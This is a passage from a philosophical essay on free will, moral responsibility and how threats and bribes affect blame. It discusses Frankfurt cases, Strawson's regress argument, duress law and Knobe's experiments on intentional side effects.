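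The commenter's two terms match "intentional" and "unconstrained" and cover most of what we ask about in daily life. Another comment suggests that these terms leave something out. A soldier who kills because of post-traumatic stress and a sociopath who kills for pleasure may be equally likely to kill again, but few people think they deserve the same sentence. If both killed intentionally and without coercion, the difference is probably in their ability to will.

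Goetz is right that we can ask which acts are wrong without asking who is free. But we still have to decide whom to blame, and intention isn't enough for that, since a two-year-old can grab a banknote on purpose without being to blame. Nothing in the exchange shows that blame also requires a will free from prior causes. Incompatibilists have two main arguments that it does.

### Could she have done otherwise?

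Their first argument starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives several reasons for accepting it. Suppose Kristin robs a bank. If we blame her, we imply that she ought to have left the money alone. Many philosophers hold, with Kant, that "ought" implies "can", because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So if we are right to blame Kristin, she could have left the money alone.

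It also seems unfair to blame people for what they couldn't avoid, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts the principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, somebody who doubts that blame requires alternatives will also doubt that *fair* blame does.

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen uses the Consequence Argument to explain why determinism would take those alternatives away. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events in the remote past. What happened before we were born isn't up to us, and neither are the laws of nature. So the consequences of these things, including our own acts, aren't up to us either.

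Even if the accomplice felt that she could leave the safe shut, such feelings are a poor guide to what a person can do. The encyclopedia gives the example of Fred, a smoker who wrongly feels able to resist a cigarette. His sister Fanny feels too weak to resist, but could have done so with a little effort.

Compatibilists need to say more than that the accomplice would have left the safe shut if she had chosen to, since a patient with abulia would also get up if he chose to. David Lewis gave a subtler answer in 1981. He agreed that nobody can break a law of nature or cause one to be broken. But the accomplice may have been able to do something ordinary, such as walking away, even though a law would have been broken if she had done it. Lewis saw nothing incredible about this second kind of ability.

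Critics find this ability too easy to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Luke, whose agoraphobia prevents him from even choosing to go outside. He will go out only if he chooses to, and he can't choose to, but on Lewis's account it doesn't follow that he is unable to go out. Compatibilists who rely on Lewis's reply must therefore explain why a phobia takes away an ability and determinism doesn't.

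### Jones and the man who never intervened

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In his example, a man named Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his reasons and acts only from fear, he isn't responsible. But if he acts entirely on his earlier decision, even though he would have given in to the threat, Frankfurt thinks the threat doesn't affect his responsibility. He concludes that we excuse coerced people when the coercion is why they acted, not because they couldn't do otherwise.

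An opponent can reply that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but would rather not reveal this. He waits for Jones to make up his mind and will step in only if Jones is about to decide against the act. Black would then do whatever it took to leave Jones without an alternative, such as using hypnosis, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

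Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had been absent. Black's presence made no difference to what Jones did or why he did it.

The best-known rejoinder, which David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane developed in the 1990s, concerns how Black knows when to step in. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face may always have twitched when he was about to choose one way, and never when he was about to choose the other. If such a sign guarantees the decision, causes beyond Jones's control produce it, and an incompatibilist will deny that he is responsible for it. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones might give no sign of deciding against the act and then decide against it anyway, before Black can stop him, in which case he had an alternative.

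Defenders of Frankfurt have redesigned the example many times to escape this dilemma, and philosophers still disagree about whether any version succeeds. The dilemma shows that the original case shouldn't convert a convinced incompatibilist. Some compatibilists also find the case unconvincing. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one that should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense principle.

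Another response, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the "flicker of freedom", is that Jones could at least have given the sign that would have made Black intervene. This seems weaker, because if the sign is only a twitch, it is hard to see why blame for a deliberate act should depend on whether Jones could have twitched.

Even if Frankfurt is right that responsibility doesn't require alternatives, determinism could still rule out responsibility for some other reason, as John Martin Fischer pointed out in his 1982 article "Responsibility and Control". Many incompatibilists now accept Frankfurt's conclusion and base their case instead on where our acts come from.

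### The ultimate source of an act

Galen Strawson argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything. The accomplice opens the safe because of the way she is. To be ultimately responsible for opening it, she would have to be responsible for being that way, at least in the respects that led her to do it, and so she must have chosen to become that way. But she would have made that choice because of the way she was then, and she would have to be responsible for that too. If we follow her choices back far enough, we reach heredity and early childhood, which she didn't choose.

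This regress resembles Ryle's objection to volitions, but it concerns a person's character rather than each act. It doesn't depend on determinism, since a random event in the accomplice's brain would not be her own doing either. Aristotle had already answered a similar worry by saying that our character results partly from our earlier choices, but this only raises the same question about those choices.

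Kane, a libertarian, thinks the regress can stop at what he calls "self-forming actions". In these, a person struggles to decide between two courses because she has strong reasons for each. Earlier causes do not settle which she will take, and by deciding she helps to form the character that leads to her later acts. Perhaps the accomplice once agonised for a week over a much smaller theft, and then took the money. When the thief approaches her about the safe, her character may make her answer certain, but Kane thinks she can still be responsible for it because of earlier choices like that one.

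A common objection is that self-forming actions look like luck. If everything about the accomplice up to the moment of choice was compatible with either decision, nothing about her explains why she took the money rather than leaving it. Kane answers that she was trying to do both, for reasons of her own, so whichever she did, she succeeded in something she was trying to do. This is a good reason to call either choice hers, but it doesn't explain why she made the worse one, which we would like to know before blaming her for it.

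Compatibilists reply that a person can be the source of an act without being the source of herself. The ancient Stoic Chrysippus believed in determinism but held that our acts are up to us when they happen "through" us, that is, when our own choices produce them rather than some outside force. Modern compatibilists add that the agent must respond to reasons or identify with the desire that moves her.

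Alfred Mele devised a hard case for this reply. In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote because she wants a man dead in thirty years. She knows the zygote will grow into Ernie, who will kill the man. Ernie meets all the usual compatibilist conditions, since he responds to reasons and fully identifies with his motives. Many people still judge that he isn't responsible, because Diana planned the killing.

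Compatibilists can look for a difference between Ernie and the rest of us, or they can accept that he is responsible. The second option seems more consistent, because Ernie would deliberate in the same way if his zygote had arisen by accident. We may be reluctant to blame him partly because we can also blame Diana, but two people can share the blame for one murder. Still, anyone who remains sure that Ernie is innocent has a good reason to doubt compatibilism.

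### Which senses survive determinism

If determinism is true, people still act intentionally. The accomplice can say why she opened the safe, and the clerk who misread the account number still didn't mean to pay the wrong man. People can also still be free from constraint. Earlier causes may have fixed what both the robber and the accomplice would do, but only the clerk acted at gunpoint. The man in Locke's locked room stays voluntarily because he likes the company, even if his liking it was inevitable.

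Whether anybody in a deterministic world can will an act depends on what the ability to will is. If it is a capacity to recognise reasons and respond to them, determinism doesn't take it away. The sleepwalker in such a world could still respond to reasons when awake but not when asleep. But if it is a power to act or refrain while everything up to the moment of choice stays exactly the same, determinism does take it away, because nobody could have done anything else. So determinism threatens only this more demanding version of the third sense.

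### Keeping the idea superficial

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought it a mistake to look for such a demanding version of the voluntary. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), he called the idea of the voluntary "essentially superficial". Queloz, who develops this remark into a full argument, treats superficiality as a strength. We can apply a superficial idea of the voluntary by looking at an act and its immediate circumstances, whereas a "deepened" one would require us to trace the act back to a will that no outside force has influenced.

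In Benjamin Libet's experiment on the will, subjects decided for themselves when to flick their wrists and noted when they formed the intention. Brain activity leading to the movement began before the time they reported. Some people have concluded that the movements weren't voluntary. Queloz replies that this follows only if a voluntary act has to start in something other than the brain. By ordinary standards, the movements were voluntary because the subjects meant to make them and were in a normal state of mind.

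Williams defined a voluntary act, roughly, as one that a person does intentionally in a normal state of mind. He thought people everywhere need to distinguish intentional acts from unintentional ones, and normal states of mind from abnormal ones. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Telemachus leaves a storeroom door ajar, and the enemies of his father, Odysseus, get the weapons inside. Telemachus admits the mistake but says he didn't mean to do it. This matters to Odysseus, because a son who had left the door open on purpose would be on the enemies' side.

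Queloz adds that the act must be uncoerced, because a threat takes away control in its own way. His definition comes close to combining the intentional, the unconstrained and the willed, but it differs because a two-year-old who grabs a banknote may be in a state of mind that is normal for him.

Queloz argues that we need an idea like this for the sake of fairness and freedom. It is fairer to blame people for what was largely under their control than for everything they cause. It also leaves them freer to plan their lives, because they can foresee what others will hold against them. If we blamed people for accidents as readily as for thefts, nobody could be sure of avoiding blame.

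But this is only *fairer*. To be completely fair, Queloz says, blame would have to rest on something that everyone totally controls and has an equal opportunity to exercise. No ordinary human capacity meets these conditions, so philosophers have imagined a will that does. Descartes described a soul that moves the body but that nothing outside it can affect, and Kant placed the free will outside the world of experience. Queloz calls this a problematic "moralization of psychology", in which the mind is conceived to fit the demands of morality. If no such will exists, the deepened idea applies to no act, and we can't use it to distinguish the accomplice from the sleepwalker.

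Queloz has a strong practical point, since we have to tell those two apart whether or not determinism is true. But his explanation of why philosophers deepen the idea doesn't refute their arguments. The Consequence Argument, for example, has no premise about fairness. He also leaves open whether a longing for fairness moved the philosophers he has in mind.

### If blame rests on luck

The strongest objection to Queloz and Williams is that a superficial idea of the voluntary lets blame depend on luck. Suppose two clerks are equally greedy and careless of others. A thief happens to approach one of them, and she becomes his accomplice. The other retires with a clean record. Michael Zimmerman (not the Zimmerman who wrote about the island factories) insists that "luck is irrelevant to moral responsibility". If he is right, we can't blame the first clerk more than the second just because the thief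 approached her. Their greed may also be due to luck, if it came from their upbringing.

Queloz accepts that some unfairness remains, and thinks we should give up the demand for a moral life free of luck. Williams thought that determinism could be reconciled with psychological ideas such as choice and intention, but not with our ethical ideas as they stand. An opponent of Queloz could argue that if blame can't be made fair, perhaps we should blame people less instead of lowering our standard of fairness. Someone facing twenty years in prison might reasonably want a better defence of the sentence than that other ways of choosing whom to punish would be even less fair.

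How serious the luck objection is depends on what we think blame involves. Philosophers use "basic desert" to mean that people deserve blame simply because of what they did, whatever good or harm blaming them would do. The objection is powerful against basic desert, especially if deserving blame means deserving to suffer. It would be hard to tell the accomplice that she deserves to suffer for its own sake when we might have done the same in her place.

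The objection has less force against the customers' resentment, or against asking her to explain herself and return the money. She knew whose savings were in the safe and could understand why that mattered. The customers can still ask why she opened it, even though she might have left it shut if her childhood had been different.

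## Why do unreasonable incentives soften praise and blame without removing responsibility?

Three bank clerks each falsify a record so that a swindler can take £20,000 from a customer's account. Neil does it for £100 and Joan for £5 million. Ruth does it because the swindler has kidnapped her daughter and will kill her unless Ruth changes the record. All three understand what they are doing and decide to do it, so they are all answerable, and the customer can fairly ask each of them for an explanation. Yet most people would blame Neil severely and Ruth hardly at all. Joan falls in between, though probably much closer to Neil.

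The threat to Ruth's daughter is an unreasonable incentive, a threat or reward so great that nobody could fairly expect a person of ordinary firmness to resist it. Such an incentive can reduce blame without removing responsibility, because being answerable for an act doesn't determine how much blame a person deserves for it.

A large incentive might make a person less at fault for several reasons. An act under great pressure may show us less about her character. Resisting may have been too hard, or required too great a sacrifice, for us to demand it. Or the incentive may have changed what it was right to do, in which case she was justified and there is nothing to blame her for.

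### What the act shows about a person

P. F. Strawson traced resentment to the ill will or indifference that people show us. On "quality of will" accounts, which build on his idea, someone deserves blame to the extent that her act shows too little concern for others. Pressure makes her concern harder to judge. Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, gives the example of missing a friend's piano recital after promising to be there. Staying at home on an ordinary evening suggests that you don't care much about your friend, but if a snowstorm has delayed all the trains, you may care enough and still stay at home.

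To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all clerks are careless of their customers and half are careful. For £100, 40% of the careless clerks and 2% of the careful ones would falsify the record. If 100 clerks of each kind received the offer, 42 would accept, and 40 of those would be careless. The probability that a clerk who accepts is careless is therefore 40/42, or about 95%.

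Now suppose that somebody threatens each clerk's child, and 90% of the careless clerks give in and falsify the record, but so do 70% of the careful ones. Of the 160 clerks who falsify it, 90 are careless, which is about 56%. The probability that any one clerk was careless was 50% before the threat, so we learn very little about whether a clerk is careless from seeing them give in. These rates are invented, as are the rates for £5 million.

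| Incentive | Careless clerks who do wrong | Careful clerks who do wrong | Chance that a wrongdoer is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| £5 million | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| Threat to a child | 90% | 70% | 56% |

Rewards can obscure good character in the same way. Suppose that, without any reward, 90% of careful people and 30% of careless people keep a certain promise. Someone who keeps it then has a 75% chance of being careful. With a large reward, 98% of careful people and 95% of careless people keep it, and the chance falls to 51%, so we would hesitate to praise a man for keeping his word when it made him rich.

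This explanation works best when we know nothing else about the person. But suppose Neil has been selling customers' personal details for years, and we already know that he is careless. Whether he falsifies the record for £100 or to save his child, we learn nothing new about his character. If blame depended only on what we learn about character from an act, he would deserve equal blame in both cases, but he seems to deserve much less when his child's life is at stake.

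Incentives seem to affect praise somewhat differently from blame. If we already know that a man is careful, and that he kept his promise because he had made it, the reward hardly lowers the praise he deserves. It only made his motives hard to see. But the threat to Neil's child lowers the blame Neil deserves even when we know everything about him.

A defender of quality of will could reply that blame for an act depends on the attitude behind that act, whatever the person is usually like. Neil's indifference to the customer helps explain why he takes £100, but he gives in to the kidnapper out of fear for his child, and a careful father might well have done the same. Hartford takes roughly this view, arguing that difficulty reduces blame only to the extent that it makes it harder to say that the person showed insufficient concern.

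This is a better explanation, and it escapes an objection to judging people by their general character. Brink, in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, argues that character is a poor test of responsibility because it excuses some people it shouldn't and fails to excuse some it should. He cites Richard Herrin, who deliberately murdered Bonnie Garland. The killing may have been out of character, but there was no evidence that his ability to understand or control what he was doing was significantly impaired. Similarly, a clerk who betrays a customer for £100 has still done so for a small sum, even if her record was spotless for thirty years. That record may persuade us that she will never do it again, but it doesn't show that she cared enough about the customer at the time.

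Hartford says that how much concern is enough depends partly on relationships, and illustrates this with the film *Force Majeure*. Tomas is having lunch at a ski resort with his wife and two small children when an avalanche seems about to hit them. He runs and leaves them behind. The snow misses them, but his wife can't forgive him. She would have no such complaint against a waiter who ran from the same danger. We expect a father to risk more for his children than a stranger would. To explain why, we have to look at what people can fairly demand of each other.

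### What we can fairly demand

Brink and Nelkin (2013) argue in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* that we should blame people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. To have this opportunity, a person must be able to recognise reasons and act on them ("normative competence"), and her situation must give her a fair chance to use these abilities ("situational control").

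Ruth is as competent as Neil. She can see why it is wrong to rob the customer, and she would stop at once if the kidnapper released her daughter at five to twelve. She remains answerable because the threat does not damage her ability to will, but she deserves less blame because it takes away her fair opportunity to do the right thing. Even a man we know to be careless deserves less blame when a kidnapper has his child, because his opportunity is as bad as hers.

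Brink and Nelkin hold that competence and situational control both come in degrees, so a person can be partly responsible and partly excused. They also suggest that competence and situational control may interact. Teenagers are usually less able than adults to resist pressure from their friends, so the same pressure might excuse a seventeen-year-old trainee more than it excuses her manager. If this is right, we can't set one level of pressure that excuses everybody.

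*Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness* (Nelkin, 2016) starts from the everyday assumption that praise and blame come in degrees. One natural way to measure the degree is by how difficult it was to do the right thing. In 2013, D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson proposed a related measure based on how responsive the person was to reasons. Roughly, the more the situation would have had to change before she acted differently, the less responsible she is.

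Coates and Swenson's proposal seems to fit phobias and addictions better than it fits threats. The clerk who is terrified of enclosed spaces hardly responds to ordinary reasons for entering the vault. But Ruth responds well to reasons, and the threat to her daughter is one of the strongest reasons she has ever had. If the threat softens blame for what she does, it must be because of what she would lose by refusing.

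Difficulty alone is too broad a measure. Hartford imagines someone who breaks the promise to attend the recital on a warm, clear evening because she finds it a drag to make an effort for her friends. Going would have been hard for her only because she didn't care enough about them, which is no excuse. In an example Hartford takes from von Kriegstein, a dying boy asks his father to cut down a tree and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in a softball match. Neither succeeds, but we blame only the father, because he could have granted the wish if he had been willing to make the effort, whereas the mother might have failed however hard she tried.

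The same idea can explain why a bribe softens blame so much less than a threat does. Joan may find £5 million extremely hard to refuse, but the difficulty comes from how much she wants the money compared with how much she cares about the customer. Ruth's difficulty comes from loving her daughter, which is no fault. Joan would also still have her salary and savings if she refused, whereas Ruth's daughter would die if Ruth did.

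We might feel some sympathy for Joan. Few of us have had to turn down £5 million, and we may suspect that we would be tempted. That is a good reason to be modest about condemning her, but it gives us little reason to think she was entitled to take the bribe. Her case is different if she needs the money for an operation that will save her child, but then the child's illness, rather than the size of the bribe, softens the blame.

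The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience are a useful test of these explanations. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Nearly two-thirds continued to the maximum, although they heard screams and then silence. If we compare each volunteer with other people, we learn fairly little about him from his going on to the maximum, because most people did so. On the invented numbers above, an act that most careful people would also do hardly counts against anyone.

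Brink denies that the volunteers could plead duress. The experimenter only made firm, polite requests, and anyone who refused would have lost almost nothing. Brink takes the visible distress of many volunteers as evidence that they were capable of doing the right thing. A defender of quality of will could agree with him by saying that most of the volunteers showed too little concern, since the average person may not care enough. But this reply again relies on a judgement about what we could fairly ask of them. The fact that most people would have done the same excuses someone only if most people would have had a decent reason to do it.

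One could object that "fair opportunity" only names what we wanted to explain, since we can't tell whether a person's opportunity was fair until we know how much she must sacrifice. The objection is partly right, because Brink and Nelkin don't offer a scale that would tell us whether the threat of a broken arm excuses a £20,000 theft. But they do tell us to compare what she would sacrifice by refusing with the seriousness of the wrong, so the same threat can excuse a lie but not a killing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* finds a similar thought in Aristotle's refusal to pardon certain acts whatever the threat, since blame in such cases clarifies and reinforces what people may expect of one another.

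### When the threat changes what is right

Ruth may not need an excuse. A child's life matters far more than £20,000, and if falsifying the record was the only way to save her daughter, it may have been the right thing to do. Brink and Nelkin say that a threat justifies giving in if the threatened evil is worse than the evil of giving in. If the threatened evil is serious but not as bad as the wrong, giving in is still wrong. The person can then be excused, wholly or partly, but only if the threat was more than someone "could or should be expected to resist".

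Suppose Ruth works at a hospital instead, and the kidnapper wants her to change a patient's recorded blood group so that his next transfusion will kill him. If she does it, she saves her daughter by killing another innocent person. Few people would call this justified, though it's easy to imagine a loving mother doing it. She has an excuse, and how complete it is depends on whether we think anyone could demand that she let her daughter die.

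Brink and Nelkin admit the line between justification and excuse isn't always clear. In their example, someone threatens to rape a person's loved one unless that person kills an innocent stranger. If we weigh the two evils impartially, killing is worse, so the threat can excuse the killing but not justify it. But many people think morality allows us to give our own families some priority. If so, we may have to weigh the evils differently, and an act that looked merely excusable might be justified.

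A justification differs in practice from an excuse even when both remove all the blame. If Ruth is right to falsify the bank's record, a colleague who knows about the kidnapping may help her do it. But nobody should help her kill the patient, however much they pity her. She remains answerable in both cases, and the bank's customer still has a good claim to get his savings back from somebody.

Reasons that fall short of a justification can also make an act less wrong. Killing the patient to save a child is not as bad as killing him for £100, because saving a child is at least an important reason. We can therefore blame Ruth less, partly because what she did was less bad and partly because it would have been so hard to refuse.

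This doesn't help Joan, because her £5 million benefits her and not the customer. A larger bribe would give her a stronger motive but no better right to his money. If she said that she meant to spend the bribe on saving lives, she would be appealing to the lives and not to the size of the bribe, and she would still have to explain why the customer had to pay for them.

### Why resisting earns extra praise

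We may admire people who hold out against a grave threat partly because their refusal is stronger evidence that they are careful. In the example of the clerks, 98% of the careful clerks and 60% of the careless ones refuse a £100 incentive, so a clerk who refuses has about a 62% probability of being careful. Under the grave threat, only 30% of the careful clerks and 10% of the careless ones refuse, so a clerk who refuses has a 75% probability of being careful.

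Refusing isn't always admirable. If Ruth let her daughter die to protect £20,000 of the bank's money, most of us would be appalled. A better example of admirable refusal is a witness who tells the truth in court even though a gang has threatened to beat her for it. We would admire her more than a witness who faced no threat.

The evidence of her good character may not explain all of this extra praise. In the invented example about promises, a person who keeps his word without a reward also has a 75% probability of being careful, but we would hardly admire him as much as someone who defies a gang. Hartford quotes Nelkin's observation that two people might act from the same high degree of moral concern when one does something easy and the other something difficult. On this interpretation, they deserve equal praise, and the difficulty only shows us how much one of them cares.

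In *Attributionism and Degrees of Praiseworthiness*, Miller argues that attributionism, the theory that people are directly responsible only for their attitudes, leaves something out. Suppose that two witnesses care equally about the truth, but only one has to tell it in front of a gang. Miller's argument implies that the threatened witness can deserve more praise because of the effort or sacrifice involved, even though the other might have done the same in her place.

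Hartford also mentions that difficulty may create concern as well as reveal it. A husband who nurses his wife through a long and painful illness may come to love her in a way he could not have if she had stayed well. This is plausible for a long illness, but less so for the witness, who may have only a few minutes to decide.

Making a large sacrifice is different from having a long inner struggle. If two clerks refuse £5 million, and one lies awake for a week while the other is never tempted, the sleepless clerk doesn't obviously deserve more praise. Hartford says that people can even seem *more* praiseworthy when doing right takes them less effort, because it comes easily to someone who cares. The threatened witness has a better claim to extra praise, since she takes a beating for telling the truth whether or not she finds the decision hard.

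### Frankfurt on irresistible threats

Ruth remains responsible because she can still weigh reasons and decide. In *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1973), Harry Frankfurt argues that a threat coerces a person only if his desire to avoid the penalty is too strong for him to resist. He then has no choice but to give in, and is not responsible for doing so. Someone who gives in because it seems sensible has made a choice and is responsible for it, even if nobody should blame him.

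Other writers have counted far more people as compelled than Frankfurt does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moritz Schlick, who wrote in 1930 that a man is unfree when someone forces him at gunpoint to do what he otherwise would not do. Frankfurt would first ask whether the man could have refused. If a clerk facing a robber calmly decides that the money isn't worth his life, Frankfurt would hold him responsible for handing it over, but he might not hold a clerk responsible if he were helpless with terror.

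Frankfurt also connects coercion with autonomy, or self-government. *Autonomy, Duress, and Coercion* (2003) explains that he and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin base autonomy on people's desires about which of their desires should move them. A victim of coercion acts from a desire that she would rather not act on. So Frankfurt can say that some offers coerce. When Joan can't resist the money, the offer coerces her if she would overcome her greed if she could, but not if she is happy to be greedy.

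This condition is hard to apply to Ruth. She probably wants her love for her daughter to move her, and she would think less of herself if it didn't. She objects to being in a situation where she can protect her daughter only by harming somebody else. Frankfurt could say that she wants to be free of the motive the kidnapper has given her, the wish to avoid his penalty, but that wish is hard to separate from her love.

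Greenspan makes a similar objection to Frankfurt's account of addiction, drawing on her own experience as a smoker. She recalls feeling conflicted about being a smoker only because the habit had ill effects. She would have been content to give up the habit and keep the desire, if that had been just as easy. So people can be unfree without regarding the desire that moves them as alien or shameful. Ruth, too, would be content to keep her feelings if the kidnapper went away.

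Another objection is that few desires are literally irresistible. Kant imagined a man who claims that he can't resist his lust, and asked whether he would control it if he were to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside the house. The legal scholar Stephen Morse makes the same point about addicts, who can resist the drug if someone holds a gun to their heads. Similarly, if Ruth would not falsify the record when doing so would kill her other children, her desire to save her daughter is not strictly irresistible.

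Brink and Nelkin reply that someone who can resist a desire in one extreme situation may be unable to resist it in others. The clerk who would enter the vault to escape a fire, for example, may be unable to go in for some coins. They accept that it can be hard to tell whether a person couldn't resist or simply didn't, but think it is no harder than telling whether he couldn't see that something was wrong or simply failed to notice. These replies make it easier to believe in irresistible desires, but they don't show that Ruth has one, since a mother who gives in to a kidnapper after careful thought is hardly like someone overcome by a phobia.

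The most serious problem with using irresistibility as a test of blame is that it favours cowards. Suppose a man dreads pain so much that he can't resist any threat of it, and he kills a stranger to avoid a bruise. Frankfurt would say that he isn't responsible for giving in, but that a brave woman who eventually reveals a password under torture she could have endured is responsible. Frankfurt recognises that we may still think badly of someone who could not control a desire, because we think he *ought* to have been able to. But then we are judging him by what we can expect of people, as Brink and Nelkin do, and not only by what he could resist.

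Frankfurt's test is more useful for finding where responsibility ends than for deciding how much blame someone deserves. If terror stops a person from considering reasons at all, her ability to will is no longer working, and there is little point in asking her why she chose as she did. If she can still consider reasons, she is answerable, and a threat can affect only how much we blame her.

### Duress in court

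Under section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, a defendant may plead duress if he gave in to a threat of unlawful force that a "person of reasonable firmness" in his situation could not have resisted. Brink and Nelkin point out that he must also not have been responsible for being in that situation. A clerk who joined a criminal gang for the money may not be able to plead duress over threats it makes when he later tries to leave.

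The Code's wording seems to concern ability, but the ability is that of an imaginary person of reasonable firmness, not the defendant. The man who would kill to avoid a bruise may have been unable to resist, but he still has no defence because such a person could have resisted. A jury has to decide how firm people ought to be, which makes the legal test closer to Brink and Nelkin's idea of fair opportunity than to Frankfurt's account.

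Brink adds that for duress, the criminal law normally requires a wrongful threat from another person that leaves no reasonable alternative. Aristotle's captain couldn't plead duress, because the danger to his ship came from a storm. He would need the separate defence of necessity, which covers choosing the lesser of two evils. Brink and Nelkin think that hard choices imposed by nature can excuse people just as threats do. This seems right about blame, since a mother who steals medicine for a dying child is under the same pressure whether the child has a fever or was poisoned by someone. The law may have practical reasons for the difference, because when a person makes the threat, there is usually someone else to punish.

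English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Howe* (1987). In that case, Lord Hailsham rejected the idea that the law should assume ordinary people are incapable of heroism when the alternative is to kill an innocent person. The Model Penal Code allows the defence even for murder. If Ruth changes the patient's blood group to save her daughter and he dies, an English court would have to convict her of murder, while a jury applying the Code could acquit her.

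The English rule has a good moral reason behind it. The patient has as much right to live as Ruth's daughter, and nobody may sacrifice his life to save hers. But this shows only that Ruth isn't justified. An excuse concedes that she did wrong, so we can't refuse it by repeating that killing is wrong. To refuse it, we would have to say we can fairly demand that every parent in her position let their child die, and imprison those who don't. Lord Hailsham's appeal to heroism makes this harder to accept, since we usually admire heroes for doing more than anyone could demand.

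The defence of duress is also all or nothing, while pressure comes in degrees. Suppose the swindler had threatened only to burn down Ruth's empty house. That may not be enough for duress, but it would be harsh to punish her as if she had done it for £100. Courts can treat the threat as mitigation, a reason for a lighter sentence. But an adult convicted of murder in England must receive a life sentence, so the judge can take the threat into account only when setting the minimum time in prison.

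People who accept enormous bribes have no equivalent defence. A court would hardly acquit Joan on the ground that £5 million was too much for a clerk of reasonable firmness to resist, and a larger bribe, if anything, tends to bring a heavier sentence. Part of the reason may be deterrence, since a strong temptation needs a strong deterrent. Joan could also have refused the money and been no worse off.

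### Where softening ends and excuse begins

The explanations put the end of blame in different places, and some of them leave no sharp boundary.

| Account | When blame softens | When the person has a full excuse or is not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about character | Careful people would often do the same | Careful and careless people would do it equally often |
| Quality of will | The act is poor evidence of too little concern | The person showed enough concern |
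| Fair opportunity | Refusing would be costly or difficult | Refusing would cost more than others can fairly demand |
| Justification | There is more to be said for the act | The act is right, so no excuse is needed |
| Frankfurt | He allows it, but his test doesn't measure it | The desire is irresistible, and the person is not responsible |
| Duress in law | At sentencing | A person of reasonable firmness would have given in |

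On the evidence account, a threat would excuse a clerk completely if it made careful and careless clerks equally likely to falsify the record, because falsifying it would then leave the probability that the clerk was careless at its initial 50%. This is an odd standard for blame, because it depends on what other people are like. If kidnappings became common and careful clerks trained themselves to resist, Ruth would deserve more blame for doing the same thing.

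Fair opportunity puts the boundary in a more sensible place, but where it falls depends on how serious the wrong is and on the person's role. A threat to her daughter excuses Ruth for robbing a customer, if she needs an excuse at all. It may or may not excuse her for killing a patient. Hartford notes that people condemned a police officer who stayed outside during a school shooting in Florida, and the captain of the *Costa Concordia*, who left in a lifeboat with many people still on board. Their lives were in danger too, but they had taken jobs in which others relied on them to face danger. A bank clerk has not agreed to do that, and we can hardly demand that she sacrifice her daughter for a customer's savings.

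## Do people's judgements of praise and blame follow these distinctions?

Arguments about voluntary action often rely on what most people would say about a case, such as a clerk who robs a customer to save her daughter. Psychologists and philosophers have tested what people say by giving them short stories and asking whether the character acted intentionally or freely, and how much praise or blame he deserves. People blame a character less when he acts under constraint. But they also seem to decide whether an act was intentional or forced partly by considering whether it was wrong, which many philosophers have found troubling.

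### The chairman and the environment

The best-known of these experiments is about foreseen side effects. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the "harm" story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. In the "help" story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care at all about helping it.

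The chairman wants to make a profit in both stories and doesn't aim at either side effect. But 82% of the people who read the harm story said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the help story said he did *not* help it intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant who wants to capture a hill orders a squad to the top, although he knows this will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire. In the other version, the same order takes them out of it. In both, he doesn't care what happens to them. Of those who read the harmful version, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, but 70% of the other readers said he did not intentionally take them out of it. On a scale from 0 to 6, ratings across the two experiments averaged 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad, but 1.4 for praise when it was good.

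In 1997, Knobe and the psychologist Bertram Malle concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. Knobe later thought this too hasty. The answers about harm conflict with Anscombe's verdict on the man who pumps poisoned water for his wages, and those about help conflict with Sidgwick's definition of intention.

Zardai reports that researchers have replicated the effect several times, with these stories and with others. But the chairman's two stories aren't perfectly matched. In one, the vice-president says the programme will raise profits "but" harm the environment, and in the other, that it will raise profits "and" help the environment. The "but" makes the harm sound like an objection, so the chairman's reply sounds like a decision to overrule it. Gustav Lymer and Olle Blomberg, whom Zardai cites, argue that researchers should pay more attention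 to natural conversation, because small changes in the order of information can alter people's verdicts.

### Zardai's rule

Zardai thinks people are right to treat the two chairmen differently. Neither chairman affects the environment intentionally, but both do so voluntarily in Hyman's sense, since they act from neither ignorance nor compulsion. Zardai proposes that a person can deserve blame for something done either intentionally or voluntarily, but praise only for something done both ways. So the chairman who harms the environment can be to blame for the harm, but the one who helps it earns no praise for the benefit.

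| Zardai's example | Intentional? | Voluntary? | What the agent can deserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer repairs a house after a disaster | Yes | Yes | Praise |
| A prisoner repairs a house because a court orders him to | Yes | No | No praise |
| Someone gives prisoners of war to a cruel commander who threatens him | Yes | No | Blame |
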